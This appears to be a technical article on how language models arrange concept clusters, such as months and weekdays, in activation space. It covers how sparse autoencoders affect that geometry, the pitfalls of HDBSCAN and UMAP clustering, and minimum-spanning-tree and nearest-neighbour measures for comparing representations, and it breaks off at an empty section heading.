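# Global geometry of concept representations in language models and the effect of sparse autoencoders

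## Concepts, clusters and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and transforms these vectors through many layers to predict the next token. Vectors for related words tend to end up near one another, so the names of the months gather in one region and the days of the week in another. The global geometry of concept representations is the arrangement of these groups, meaning which ones are neighbours and how far apart they are. Much of what researchers know about this geometry comes from sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks rewrite each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and this rewriting can change how the groups are arranged.

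### Activations in the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks in which an attention layer moves information between tokens and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. A block does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its own output to that vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the state at one token position after block $\ell$ as

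$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the initial state and each $\Delta h$ is the update from one component, either an attention head or the feed-forward layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) uses "residual stream vector" for the activations at any point along this path. Geometry depends on the layer, so an "activation" in what follows is the residual-stream vector of one token at one stated layer. It is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, with $d$ equal to 768 in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

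Distances in that space are easy to misread. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the length of residual-stream vectors grows exponentially across the layers of several models, so the same distance can be large at an early layer and small at a late one. The primer also describes anisotropy, which means that the vectors of randomly chosen tokens tend to point in similar directions. Two unrelated words can therefore have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors), so closeness is informative only when compared with how close unrelated tokens are.

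### Concepts, and why related ones lie close together

"Concept" has no agreed definition in this literature. Most experiments use a family of words with well-known relations, such as months, weekdays or chemical elements. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fill one slot in a sentence template with each value of a concept, such as age, temperature or colour, and record the resulting activations. In this usage, the months are the concept and March is one of its values. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a "feature" as a function that maps some subset of possible inputs to a vector of $d_f$ numbers. A feature is a hypothesis about what the model encodes, and it may not match a concept that researchers named in advance.

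Why should March lie near April at all? The best-developed answer comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, who start with word-embedding models such as word2vec. These learn a single vector per word from nothing but counts of which words appear near which. The relevant statistic is roughly

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

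where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur in the same window of text and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. The entry is positive for words that keep company more often than chance. Training makes the word vectors encode the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, and with enough dimensions the inner product of two word vectors recovers the matrix entry. Words that occur together then point the same way.

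How often two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the interval between them. A matrix with this property on a repeating cycle has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors, so plotting the months along the leading pair places them on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues erased every month-with-month entry from a co-occurrence matrix built on English Wikipedia, and the circle still appeared in 1,000-dimensional embeddings (their plot omits May). They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, such as "ski", which appears with December, and "beach", which appears with August, and say these are enough to recover the order of the months.

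Their proof covers only word embeddings. For large language models, they show that the predicted shapes match but don't derive why. Unlike fixed word vectors, a language model's representations also adjust to context. For example, "May" can also be a verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it names a month, the representations of the months become more circular through the layers. So co-occurrence explains a good deal of why related concepts are close together, but probably not everything about their positions in a given layer.

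### Inside a cluster and between clusters

The word "March" gets a slightly different activation in every context, so a few hundred sentences that mention the twelve months give a cloud of points for each month. A group of nearby points like this is a cluster, and its mean is the centroid. A cluster's internal shape may be tight or loose, round or elongated, in one piece or several. The global arrangement is how the clusters lie relative to one another, and it can vary independently of their internal shapes. For example, every cluster could double in width while the centroids stayed where they were.

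In a layer-30 plot from Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" drift towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous ring of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for activations that fill the gaps between weekdays. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, they found neighbouring weekday centroids 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time to the sentence moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees. A phrase unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Pushing an activation along the ring barely changed the model's predicted hour. When they put all seven days into the same natural context, changing that context shifted all seven together without rotating them.

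This looks much more like seven clusters arranged in a circle than one ring-shaped object, at least in early layers. However, when Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in the same model from one weekday's centroid to the next, the output changed smoothly, and Gupta and colleagues found a step-like response at layer 2 but a smoother one at layer 28. For the months, Engels and colleagues describe points bunched at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with nothing between them. The centroids form a circle on either reading, so the dispute matters more for interpretation than for arrangement.

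What counts as a cluster also depends on scale. At a coarse enough scale, all twelve months form a single cluster among weekdays, planets and colours. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, use "local" for a cluster within one concept and "global" for the collection of that concept's clusters. They used an algorithm to find the clusters, and it returned more than twelve for the months in each of three models. Their clusters therefore don't match the months one-to-one, whereas each centroid in the weekday work belongs to one named day by construction.

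### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The coordinates of an activation do not correspond to concepts one by one. The standard explanation is superposition: a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Engels and colleagues restate the hypothesis, which goes back to work by Elhage and others in 2022, as

$$x(t) = \sum_i v_i f_i(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the activation for input $t$, each $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and each $v_i$ is its direction. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. The hypothesis requires only that any two be nearly at right angles, with an inner product no larger than some small $\delta$. Because few features are active on any one input, the overlaps cause little interference. Engels and colleagues extend the sum to features of two or more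 dimensions, which would make the circle of months one feature rather than a dozen.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the sum. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the basic version, with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder maps the activation $x$ to a latent code $z$ of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is much larger than $d$ and nearly all the numbers are zero. Each entry of the code is a latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds the results to $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, giving $\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B have 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions,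 with sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. An SAE could reduce this penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes the usual fix, which is to hold the decoder directions at length one.

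The variants differ mainly in how they produce the zeros:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty above for sparsity.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and discards the rest.
- A JumpReLU SAE, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced, zeroes every value below a positive threshold, and its training penalises the number of active latents instead of their total size.

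*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each sparse autoencoder variant suits some shapes of concept better than others.

The SAE loss is a sum over single tokens, and no term in it compares one activation with another. Training therefore never directly rewards an SAE for keeping the representation of March near that of April. If this arrangement survives, it is a side effect of reconstructing each activation well.

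### Four objects with four geometries

A researcher who trains an SAE on the residual stream can measure four sets of points, and papers often call each of them "the representation".

| Object | Where it lies | One point for each |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation $x$ | activation space, $d$ dimensions | token |
| Latent code $z$ | code space, $n$ dimensions, mostly zeros | token |
| Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | activation space, $d$ dimensions | token |
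| Decoder direction $d_i$ | activation space, $d$ dimensions | latent |

In an idealized example, the raw activations of the months form a circle, and an SAE assigns each month its own latent, which fires with strength 1 while all others stay at zero. Any two of the twelve latent codes are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so January is no closer to February than to July, and the codes lose the circular arrangement. Each month's reconstruction is its decoder direction plus a constant, so the reconstructions form a circle if the twelve decoder directions do. Whether an SAE preserves the arrangement can therefore depend on whether we look at its codes or its reconstructions.

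The general relation between the two spaces is

$$\lVert \hat{x} - \hat{x}'\rVert^2 = (z - z')^{\top} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(z - z')$$

Distances between codes match distances between reconstructions for every pair of codes only if the decoder directions are orthonormal, which is impossible when there are more latents than dimensions. If every reconstruction is within $\varepsilon$ of its raw activation, replacing activations with reconstructions changes pairwise distances by at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound depends on the largest error, but people usually report reconstruction quality as an average over ordinary text, where month names are rare, so an SAE can score well overall and still distort the distances between months.

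In practice, Bhalla and colleagues find that their SAEs spread a concept over many partly redundant latents, more than its dimension requires. Some latents for years respond to the last digit and so fire every ten years, which would pull 1985 towards 1995 in code space. The researchers also plotted the weekdays and the colours in four ways, using three latents for each concept: the raw activations, those activations projected onto the span of the three decoder directions, reconstructions from those latents alone, and the latent values themselves as coordinates. The plots differed, and the projection came closest to the raw geometry.

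The best-known picture of the months, a circle, combines decoder directions with reconstructions. Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder directions of an SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small by cosine similarity, set all latents outside one group to zero, and plotted the resulting partial reconstructions. Bhalla and colleagues doubt that selecting latents by decoder similarity works in general. In their test, it failed to show which latents belonged to the same concept, while statistics of which latents fire together did better. However, the test covered only nine latents from three concepts, and Engels and colleagues did find the months using decoder similarity.

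Sun and colleagues ask whether structure of this kind forms during the model's own training or comes from the SAE's encoding. The circle itself fairly clearly doesn't come from the SAE, because Engels and colleagues also found it in raw activations at layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, and Karkada and colleagues found it in plain word embeddings. But the circle describes only the coarse arrangement of twelve points. It is much less clear whether an SAE preserves the distances between many clusters, or the order in which they neighbour one another. This is the first of two questions that the rest of the evidence addresses, and any answer has to specify which object was measured.

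The second question is whether separately trained models arrange concepts in the same way. The co-occurrence theory gives some reason to expect this, since similar training texts have similar word statistics. It also makes such agreement less informative. If word counts from Wikipedia are enough to arrange the months in a circle, two large models that share the circle may have little in common beyond the language they learned from. The answer also depends on whether we compare activations or SAE codes. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different sets of latents can cover the same underlying shape equally well, so two SAEs may produce dissimilar codes even where the underlying activations agree.

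## Choosing the concepts and finding their clusters

Before measuring whether an SAE preserves the arrangement of clusters, or whether two models share it, a researcher has to choose the words, the sentences around them, the tokens and the layer, and then decide what counts as one cluster. The results depend partly on these choices, some of which can produce clusters that have little to do with meaning.

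### Words, prompts, tokens and layers

A small set of words with a known order, such as the twelve months, can be checked against that order but provides few points. Larger sets provide more points but usually have no agreed arrangement for comparison. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used THINGSplus, a human-curated list of 1,448 concepts in 53 categories such as mammals and food. Sun and colleagues chose concepts whose keywords already formed clusters. This suits a study of what an SAE does to clusters, but it rules out any conclusion about how common such clusters are.

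Different prompts can also produce the same activation. Sun and colleagues list 60 prompts for the months, five for each. Those for February are the bare name, "February follows January.", "February in winter.", "Month two is February." and "The month of February." The models in their study are causal, meaning that the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so varying the text after a word doesn't change the word's activation. Three of the five prompts begin with the month, so its activation is the same in all three.

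The next choice is which tokens to keep. Sun and colleagues filtered out prepositions, conjunctions and end-of-text markers but kept other words. In GPT-2 Small, their algorithm found 22 clusters for the months, each with at least ten points, for a total of at least 220. But month names appear only 64 times in the 60 prompts, so most of the clustered points can't be month names, and some of the "month" clusters may consist of words like "follows" or "winter". Keeping only the month names avoids this problem. If a tokenizer splits a name into pieces, the last piece is the natural choice, because its activation can reflect the whole word.

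The apparent geometry also depends on the layer and the kind of plot, so a single layer and a single plot are weak evidence for a claim about the model. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky, 2024) measured concept categories at several layers of LLaMa-3-8B and found that their geometry varied with depth. Yan and colleagues plotted SAE features related to THINGSplus concepts for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The features looked densely packed in early layers, formed two large groups in the middle and merged again later. A second kind of plot, which covers the original space with small overlapping balls and links those that share points, instead showed several smaller groups in the middle layers.

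### Labelled and discovered clusters

The simplest way to define clusters is by label, so that all activations of "March" form one cluster. This gives twelve centroids for the months in every layer and model, and each can be matched to the centroid with the same label in another layer or model. However, a labelled centroid exists whether or not the points form a group. If "May" the month and "may" the verb lie far apart, giving them the same label puts the centroid in the empty space between them.

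The alternative is to let an algorithm find the clusters from the activations alone. This can reveal that one word's activations form two groups or that two words share one group. But the algorithm may find different numbers of clusters in two representations, leaving no obvious way to pair the clusters. Labels seem the better default for comparing arrangements, and discovered clusters can be used to check that the labels describe real groups.

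### How HDBSCAN finds clusters

HDBSCAN is a common algorithm for this purpose. It looks for dense regions with sparser space between them. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python library that implements it, describes five steps:

1. For each point, find the core distance, which is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then replace the distance between any two points $a$ and $b$ with $\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a), \mathrm{core}_k(b), d(a,b)\}$. This moves isolated points away from everything else and leaves dense regions almost unchanged.
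2. Connect all points with a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that joins them. This tree joins individual tokens, whereas the spanning trees that researchers use to measure arrangement join centroids.
3. Remove the edges from longest to shortest, so that the points split into smaller and smaller groups.
4. Count a split as real only if both parts reach a minimum size. Otherwise, treat the larger part as the same cluster with a few points missing.
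5. Keep the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances. With $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$, the stability of a cluster is $\sum_p (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}})$, where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the level at which the cluster appears and $\lambda_p$ the level at which point $p$ leaves it. A cluster stays whole if its stability is greater than the combined stability of its parts.

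Points outside every selected cluster get the label −1, for noise.

Two settings mostly determine the clusters. The minimum size in step four is `min_cluster_size`, and the $k$ in step one is `min_samples`, where higher values label more points as noise. In a handwritten-digits example from hdbscan's guide, raising `min_cluster_size` from 15 to 60 leaves only two clusters. Much of this happens because `min_samples` defaults to the value of `min_cluster_size`, so it rises too. Setting `min_samples` back to 15 restores most of the earlier clusters.

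Araujo Neto, Sander and Campello (2017), in *Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies*, report that small changes in `min_samples` usually make little difference, but that a good value is hard to choose and some clusters appear only at certain values. Their method computes over a hundred hierarchies with about as much computation as two ordinary runs, so there is little reason to try only one setting.

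### What UMAP adds

HDBSCAN works poorly in high dimensions because points are rarely dense anywhere. umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering* illustrates this with MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. After principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, reduced the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN assigned only 17% of them to clusters. After UMAP reduced them to two dimensions, HDBSCAN assigned 99%, and agreement with the true digits was 0.92 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the score expected from random grouping. Sun and colleagues also used UMAP, reducing their data to 50 dimensions before running HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 10.

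UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) builds a graph of near neighbours and then lays it out in fewer dimensions. As *UMAP* (2018) describes the method, it first finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point $x_i$ and gives each link a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ until the weights from $x_i$ add up to $\log_2 k$. It then combines the weights for the two directions of each link into a single weight, $w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$. To draw the map, it starts from a rough layout computed from the graph, then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly sampled pairs apart.

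UMAP's `n_neighbors` setting controls the balance between fine detail and larger structure. Its other main setting, `min_dist`, controls how tightly points can pack in the map, and *UMAP* describes it as essentially aesthetic. For clustering, the umap-learn documentation raises `n_neighbors` from its default of 15 to 30 and sets `min_dist` to zero. According to the same documentation, UMAP doesn't fully preserve density and can split one cluster into several. Along with the extra tokens, this may partly explain why the months formed more than twelve clusters.

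### Why distances on the map are unreliable

Suppose each month has 200 distinct activations in a compact group. With `n_neighbors` at 15, every activation's nearest neighbours may all be from its own month, and the graph then has no links between months. Moving the March group ten times further away would not change the graph. The distance between months on the map would come from the starting layout and the repulsion between points.

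*ClusterGraph* (2024) shows the effect on real data by taking ten clusters from a UMAP plot and computing the distances between them in the original ten-dimensional space. One cluster that looked like an outlier on the plot was not an outlier in the original space, and another that looked central was far from the rest. Most near neighbours were the same in both. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters in plots made with UMAP or the older method t-SNE may not match those in the original space.

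It is less clear how much the map changes between runs. According to *SQuadMDS* (2022), two runs from different random starting positions will very likely have different global layouts. *ActUp* (2023) agrees that clusters move but reports that the relevant relationships between them stay consistent. *UMAP* found that its maps of subsamples of a million cell measurements were more stable than those of t-SNE. A stable map can still be inaccurate, since a method can make the same distortion every time. *UMAP* also says that its method may not be the best choice when global structure is the main interest.

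SAE latent codes may be especially hard to map reliably. If each month had its own latent, as in the idealized example, all twelve codes would be equally far apart. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) tested UMAP on 200 equidistant points and found that tiny changes to the points produced very different maps. It also compared a real dataset with a nearly equidistant imitation, and the UMAP maps of the two showed much the same clusters in different positions. Real codes are a less extreme case because they share some latents, but a map of them still needs to be checked against the original distances.

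Two separately fitted maps also have no common scale. Multiplying every activation by ten makes every $d_{ij}$, $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ ten times larger but leaves every weight the same, so UMAP lays out the same graph. A total distance of 100 on one map and 200 on another therefore doesn't mean that the clusters in the second representation are more spread out. *EmbedOR* (2025) standardises distances before comparing maps for this reason, and *UMAP* rescales its maps before aligning them. Rescaling makes the shapes comparable but can't recover the original sizes, which have to be measured in the original space.

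### Clusters that do not follow meaning

Even in the original space, tokens may group by something other than the concept. Prompt template is an obvious candidate. A simple model of the activation of month $m$ in template $t$ is

$$x_{m,t} = \mu + a_m + b_t + e_{m,t}$$

where $\mu$ is a common mean, $a_m$ is the effect of the month, $b_t$ is the effect of the template and $e_{m,t}$ is whatever remains. If every month appears once in every template, $b_t$ shifts all twelve centroids equally and cancels out of the distances between them. "September begins the fall." breaks this design because no other month can fill the slot. A clustering algorithm also works on single tokens, where $b_t$ does not cancel, so it may return one cluster per template. Subtracting each template's mean removes $b_t$. The model is only approximate, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim did find that changing the context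 moved all seven weekdays together.

Token position can have the same effect, particularly at the start of a text, where many models produce activations with unusually large norms. So can word length, which is also a known distractor among SAE decoder directions. Several element names end in "-ium", so if a tokenizer splits them there, helium and sodium may look alike because they share a last piece. Such cases can be found by computing the adjusted Rand index between the discovered clusters and each candidate: month, template, position and number of pieces. If the index is higher for template than for month, the clusters mostly reflect template. Shuffling the month labels within each template gives a baseline, because the distances between centroids should shrink if the labels matter.

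Anisotropy causes a different problem. Sun and colleagues cite Ethayarajh's finding that it occurs in every layer after the input. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared vector. The cosine similarity between any two activations is then $100/101$, or about 0.99, even though the similarity between their individual parts is zero. Subtracting the mean (centring) brings the similarity between activations down to about zero.

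Cosine similarities depend on which mean is subtracted. If it is the mean of the twelve month centroids, the centred vectors add up to zero, and if they have equal length, their average pairwise cosine similarity must be $-1/11$. A mean over ordinary text avoids this but may leave in a component that all months share. Centring does not change Euclidean distances or remove a direction along which activations vary enormously. Checking how much of the total variance the first few principal components hold can reveal such a direction, and repeating the measurement without those components shows whether they affect the result. If the calendar order disappears when they are removed, they probably carried part of the concept.

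Too few tokens make clusters look further apart than they are. For independently sampled sentences, the expected squared distance between two estimated centroids is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2 + \frac{s_a^2}{n_a} + \frac{s_b^2}{n_b}$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the true centroids of two words, $\hat\mu_a$ and $\hat\mu_b$ are the estimates from $n_a$ and $n_b$ activations, and $s^2$ is the total variance inside a cluster. With five tokens each and equal variances, two words with identical true centroids would still appear to be $0.4s^2$ apart in squared distance. With fifty, this drops to $0.04s^2$. Repeated copies of one activation do not count as extra tokens. Computing the centroids separately from two halves of the templates shows whether the distances are reliable.

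Small samples also affect the algorithms. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of ten cannot form a separate cluster for a month with five tokens. *UMAP* advises care with fewer than 500 points and warns that the method can find structure in noise.

### A procedure for the twelve months

1. Choose all twelve months before looking at any activations. Record any month left out and the reason.
2. Write about 50 templates that work for every month, with varied context before the month name and no other month in the sentence. This gives 600 activations. Record the full text of every prompt.
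3. Keep only the last token of the month name. Record its position, the number of pieces in the name and the length of the activation.
4. Repeat the analysis at an early, a middle and a late layer. Record the exact point in the model where each activation comes from.
5. Subtract each template's mean, then compute the twelve labelled centroids and all 66 distances between them in the original space. Record the distances before and after the subtraction, the variance inside each cluster and the share of variance in the leading components.
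6. Recompute the distances from each half of the templates, and again with month labels shuffled within templates. Record how well the halves agree and the range of results from the shuffles.
7. Run HDBSCAN on the original activations, then on a UMAP reduction with several random seeds. Record every setting, the share of points in noise and the adjusted Rand index against month and template. Use the UMAP plot as an illustration only, and take all distances from step 5.

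## Graph-based measures of arrangement

A hundred centroids have 4,950 pairwise distances. Researchers often summarize these distances by treating the centroids as nodes in a graph and keeping only a few of the links. They then measure either how long the links are or which clusters they join. These two measures can give very different results, because the total spread of the clusters can stay the same while most clusters get new neighbours.

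### Building the tree

Suppose five centroids lie in a plane at A(0,0), B(3,0), C(3,4), D(10,4) and E(10,2). Their minimum spanning tree (MST) is the shortest set of links that joins them all. An MST has no loops and has one fewer link than it has points.

Kruskal's algorithm builds the minimum spanning tree by going through the pairs of points from closest to furthest. It joins a pair if the two points are not yet connected, even indirectly, and skips the pair otherwise.

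| Pair | Distance | Step | Separate pieces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 2 | join | 4 |
| AB | 3 | join | 3 |
| BC | 4 | join | 2 |
| AC | 5 | skip | 2 |
| CD | 7 | join | 1 |

The tree therefore consists of DE, AB, BC and CD, with a total length of 16. It excludes AC, which is shorter than CD, because A and C are already connected through B.

Kruskal's algorithm takes the shortest link each time, and this gives the shortest tree overall. If the points are divided into any two groups and no two distances are equal, the minimum tree must contain the shortest link between the groups. Otherwise, adding that link would close a loop that crosses between the groups a second time along a longer link, and removing the longer link would leave a shorter tree. Every link that the algorithm accepts is the shortest one between some connected piece and the rest of the points, so it must belong to the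 minimum tree. If one of the two groups is a single point, the same argument shows that the tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour.

### Merge events and Betti 0

The same tree appears in persistent homology, a method that records how the shape of a set of points changes as a distance threshold grows. Its zero-dimensional part, written $H_0$, tracks only the number of connected pieces. At a threshold of zero, each of the five points is its own piece. As the threshold rises, every pair within that distance gets a link, and pieces merge at 2, 3, 4 and 7. The link AC appears at 5 but causes no merge, because A and C are already in the same piece.

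*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the links merging pieces of the threshold graph are always the edges of the tree, if ties are broken by a fixed rule. After each pair is processed, the partial tree and the threshold graph have the same connected pieces, so a new link merges two pieces of the threshold graph exactly when Kruskal's algorithm accepts it. *Randomly Weighted d-complexes* (2017) extends this correspondence to higher-dimensional counterparts of the tree.

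The merge distances therefore add up to the length of the tree. Some papers instead grow a ball around each point, and two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between the points. *Chromatic Topological Data Analysis* (2024) uses this convention, under which the merge values add up to half the length of the tree, or 8 in the example.

Betti 0 is the number of connected pieces at a chosen threshold. It equals one plus the number of tree edges longer than the threshold. For the five points, Betti 0 is 3 at a threshold of 3.5 and 2 at a threshold of 6.

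Sun and colleagues use Betti 0 to check whether each cluster is a single piece. They count the pieces in each cluster that remain separate beyond a distance of about 0.1, then average over clusters. The result depends on the units. With a threshold of 0.1, the five example points have a Betti 0 of 5, but dividing all coordinates by 100 shrinks the longest edge to 0.07 and lowers Betti 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues also compute this count on UMAP maps, which have no common scale. If all the points in a cluster are more than 0.1 apart, the count is just the number of points, whatever the shape of the cluster. A higher average after encoding could mean that clusters broke up, that they gained points, or that the map stretched.

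### MST weight

For the arrangement of the clusters themselves, Sun and colleagues use the total length of the tree over the centroids:

$$W = \sum_{(i,j)\in T}\lVert c_i - c_j\rVert_2$$

Here $c_i$ is the centroid of cluster $i$ and $T$ is the set of tree edges. The paper's main text loosely describes this as the sum of the distances between cluster centres, but the formula in its appendix includes only the tree edges. In the example, adding all ten distances would give 64.6 instead of the tree's smaller total.

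Changing the example in simple ways shows what the weight responds to:

| Change | MST weight | Mean edge | Edges shared with the original tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Halve all coordinates | 8 | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Swap the labels A and D | 16 | 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete D | 14.3 | 4.8 | not defined |

Halving the coordinates halves the weight but keeps the arrangement's shape and neighbours. Swapping two labels changes the neighbours but leaves the weight at 16. A now sits next to E, and D next to B, so only the edge BC remains. Similarly, shuffling all twelve month names among the centroids would not change the weight, so an unchanged weight is no evidence that an SAE kept March next to April.

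Deleting D lowers the tree's weight because the tree has one fewer edge, even though A, B, C and E have not moved. The mean edge length rises because the short edge DE disappears and E now connects across the gap to B or C, a distance of $\sqrt{53}$ (about 7.3).

The tree's weight can add little to a plain average of all the distances. In finance, researchers have long built such trees from the correlations between stock prices. Onnela, Chakraborti and colleagues, in *Asset trees and asset graphs in financial markets*, followed 477 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange over 20 years. The mean tree edge and the mean of all distances had a correlation of 0.98 over time, so either would have done for most purposes. The two measures can change by different amounts when large groups move. If D and E move ten units to the right, the weight rises by 63%, from 16 to 26, because the tree crosses the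 gap once. The mean distance rises by 91%, from 6.5 to 12.3, because six of the ten pairs cross it.

### MST overlap

MST overlap compares the edges instead of their lengths. For two representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same $m$ items, it is

$$\frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{m-1}$$

You et al. introduced this overlap measure, which they called $H_0$ skeleton overlap, to compare vision models with language models. Swapping A and D gives an overlap of 0.25. A weight can be computed for any set of clusters, but overlap requires each cluster in one representation to have a known counterpart in the other, so it suits labelled clusters better than discovered ones.

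The score depends only on the rank order of the distances. Squaring every distance in the example would leave the same four edges in the tree, though their total length would rise from 16 to 78. Two representations can therefore have an overlap of 1 even if the clusters are evenly spaced in one and bunched into distant groups in the other.

You and colleagues also define a version that includes distance. They divide all distances in each representation by their 90th percentile, which puts both on a common scale, and then give each shared edge a weight of

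$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j) - \log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D$ is the rescaled distance and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. An edge that is 20% longer in one representation than in the other counts as 0.83 of a match at $\tau = 1$, 0.16 at $\tau = 0.1$ and practically nothing at $\tau = 0.01$.

A tree is an awkward summary of a circle because it cannot contain a loop. If the months form a ring in calendar order, the tree includes eleven of the twelve links between neighbouring months and leaves out the longest. The trees for two models with the same ring may leave out different links, in which case they share ten of their eleven links, an overlap of 0.91. A missing link between December and January doesn't mean the two months are far apart.

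Trees on small sets of points also overlap a good deal by chance. Randomly shuffling the labels of one tree gives an expected overlap of $2/m$, which is 0.4 for five points and 0.17 for twelve.

### Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap

A simpler comparison skips the tree and asks whether each item has the same close neighbours in both representations. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in $X$, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is

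$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every item has the same $k$ neighbours in both, and a score of 0 means that no item keeps any of its neighbours. In the example with $k=1$, the nearest neighbours of A, B, C, D and E are B, A, B, E and D. After A and D swap labels, only C keeps its neighbour, so the score is 0.2.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) made this measure popular for comparing different kinds of models. The paper adopted it after a stricter score, centred kernel alignment, showed only a very weak trend towards agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) follows the same procedure and first scales every vector to length one, so that the nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance are also the nearest by cosine similarity. This scaling discards any information in the vectors' lengths.

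The choice of $k$ should take into account the number of items, $m$. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) derives the score expected from unrelated representations, which is $k/(m-1)$. With the common setting $k = 10$, this chance score is about 0.01 for a thousand items but 0.91 for the twelve months, since each month has only eleven possible neighbours. Setting $k = 2$ suits the months better, because each month has two adjacent months, and the chance score is 0.18. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the ratio of $k$ to $m$ sets the range of distances that the score covers. Adding items while keeping $k$ fixed restricts the comparison to closer neighbours, so scores from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

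Neighbour overlap can also miss changes in how groups lie relative to one another. If D moves to (−7,0) and E to (−7,−2), the pair ends up on the far side of A. Every point keeps its nearest neighbour, so the score at $k=1$ is a perfect 1. The tree now connects the pair through AD instead of CD, so the MST overlap drops to 0.75, although the tree's weight is still 16. You et al. call MST overlap a global measure because a tree has to connect distant groups, while neighbour links may leave them separate.

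Shi and colleagues object that most of the tree is still local. Links between nearest neighbours make up at least half of any minimum spanning tree, and three of the four links in the example. Across the pairs of vision and language models they tested, about 88% of the shared links were between nearest neighbours, so MST overlap mostly repeated the neighbour overlap at $k=1$. This objection seems strongest when the points are single inputs, as they were in both papers. When the points are centroids, even a nearest-neighbour link joins two different clusters and gives some information about their arrangement. But researchers who claim agreement between larger groups should report separately how many of the shared links, like CD, do not join nearest neighbours.

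### Making weights comparable

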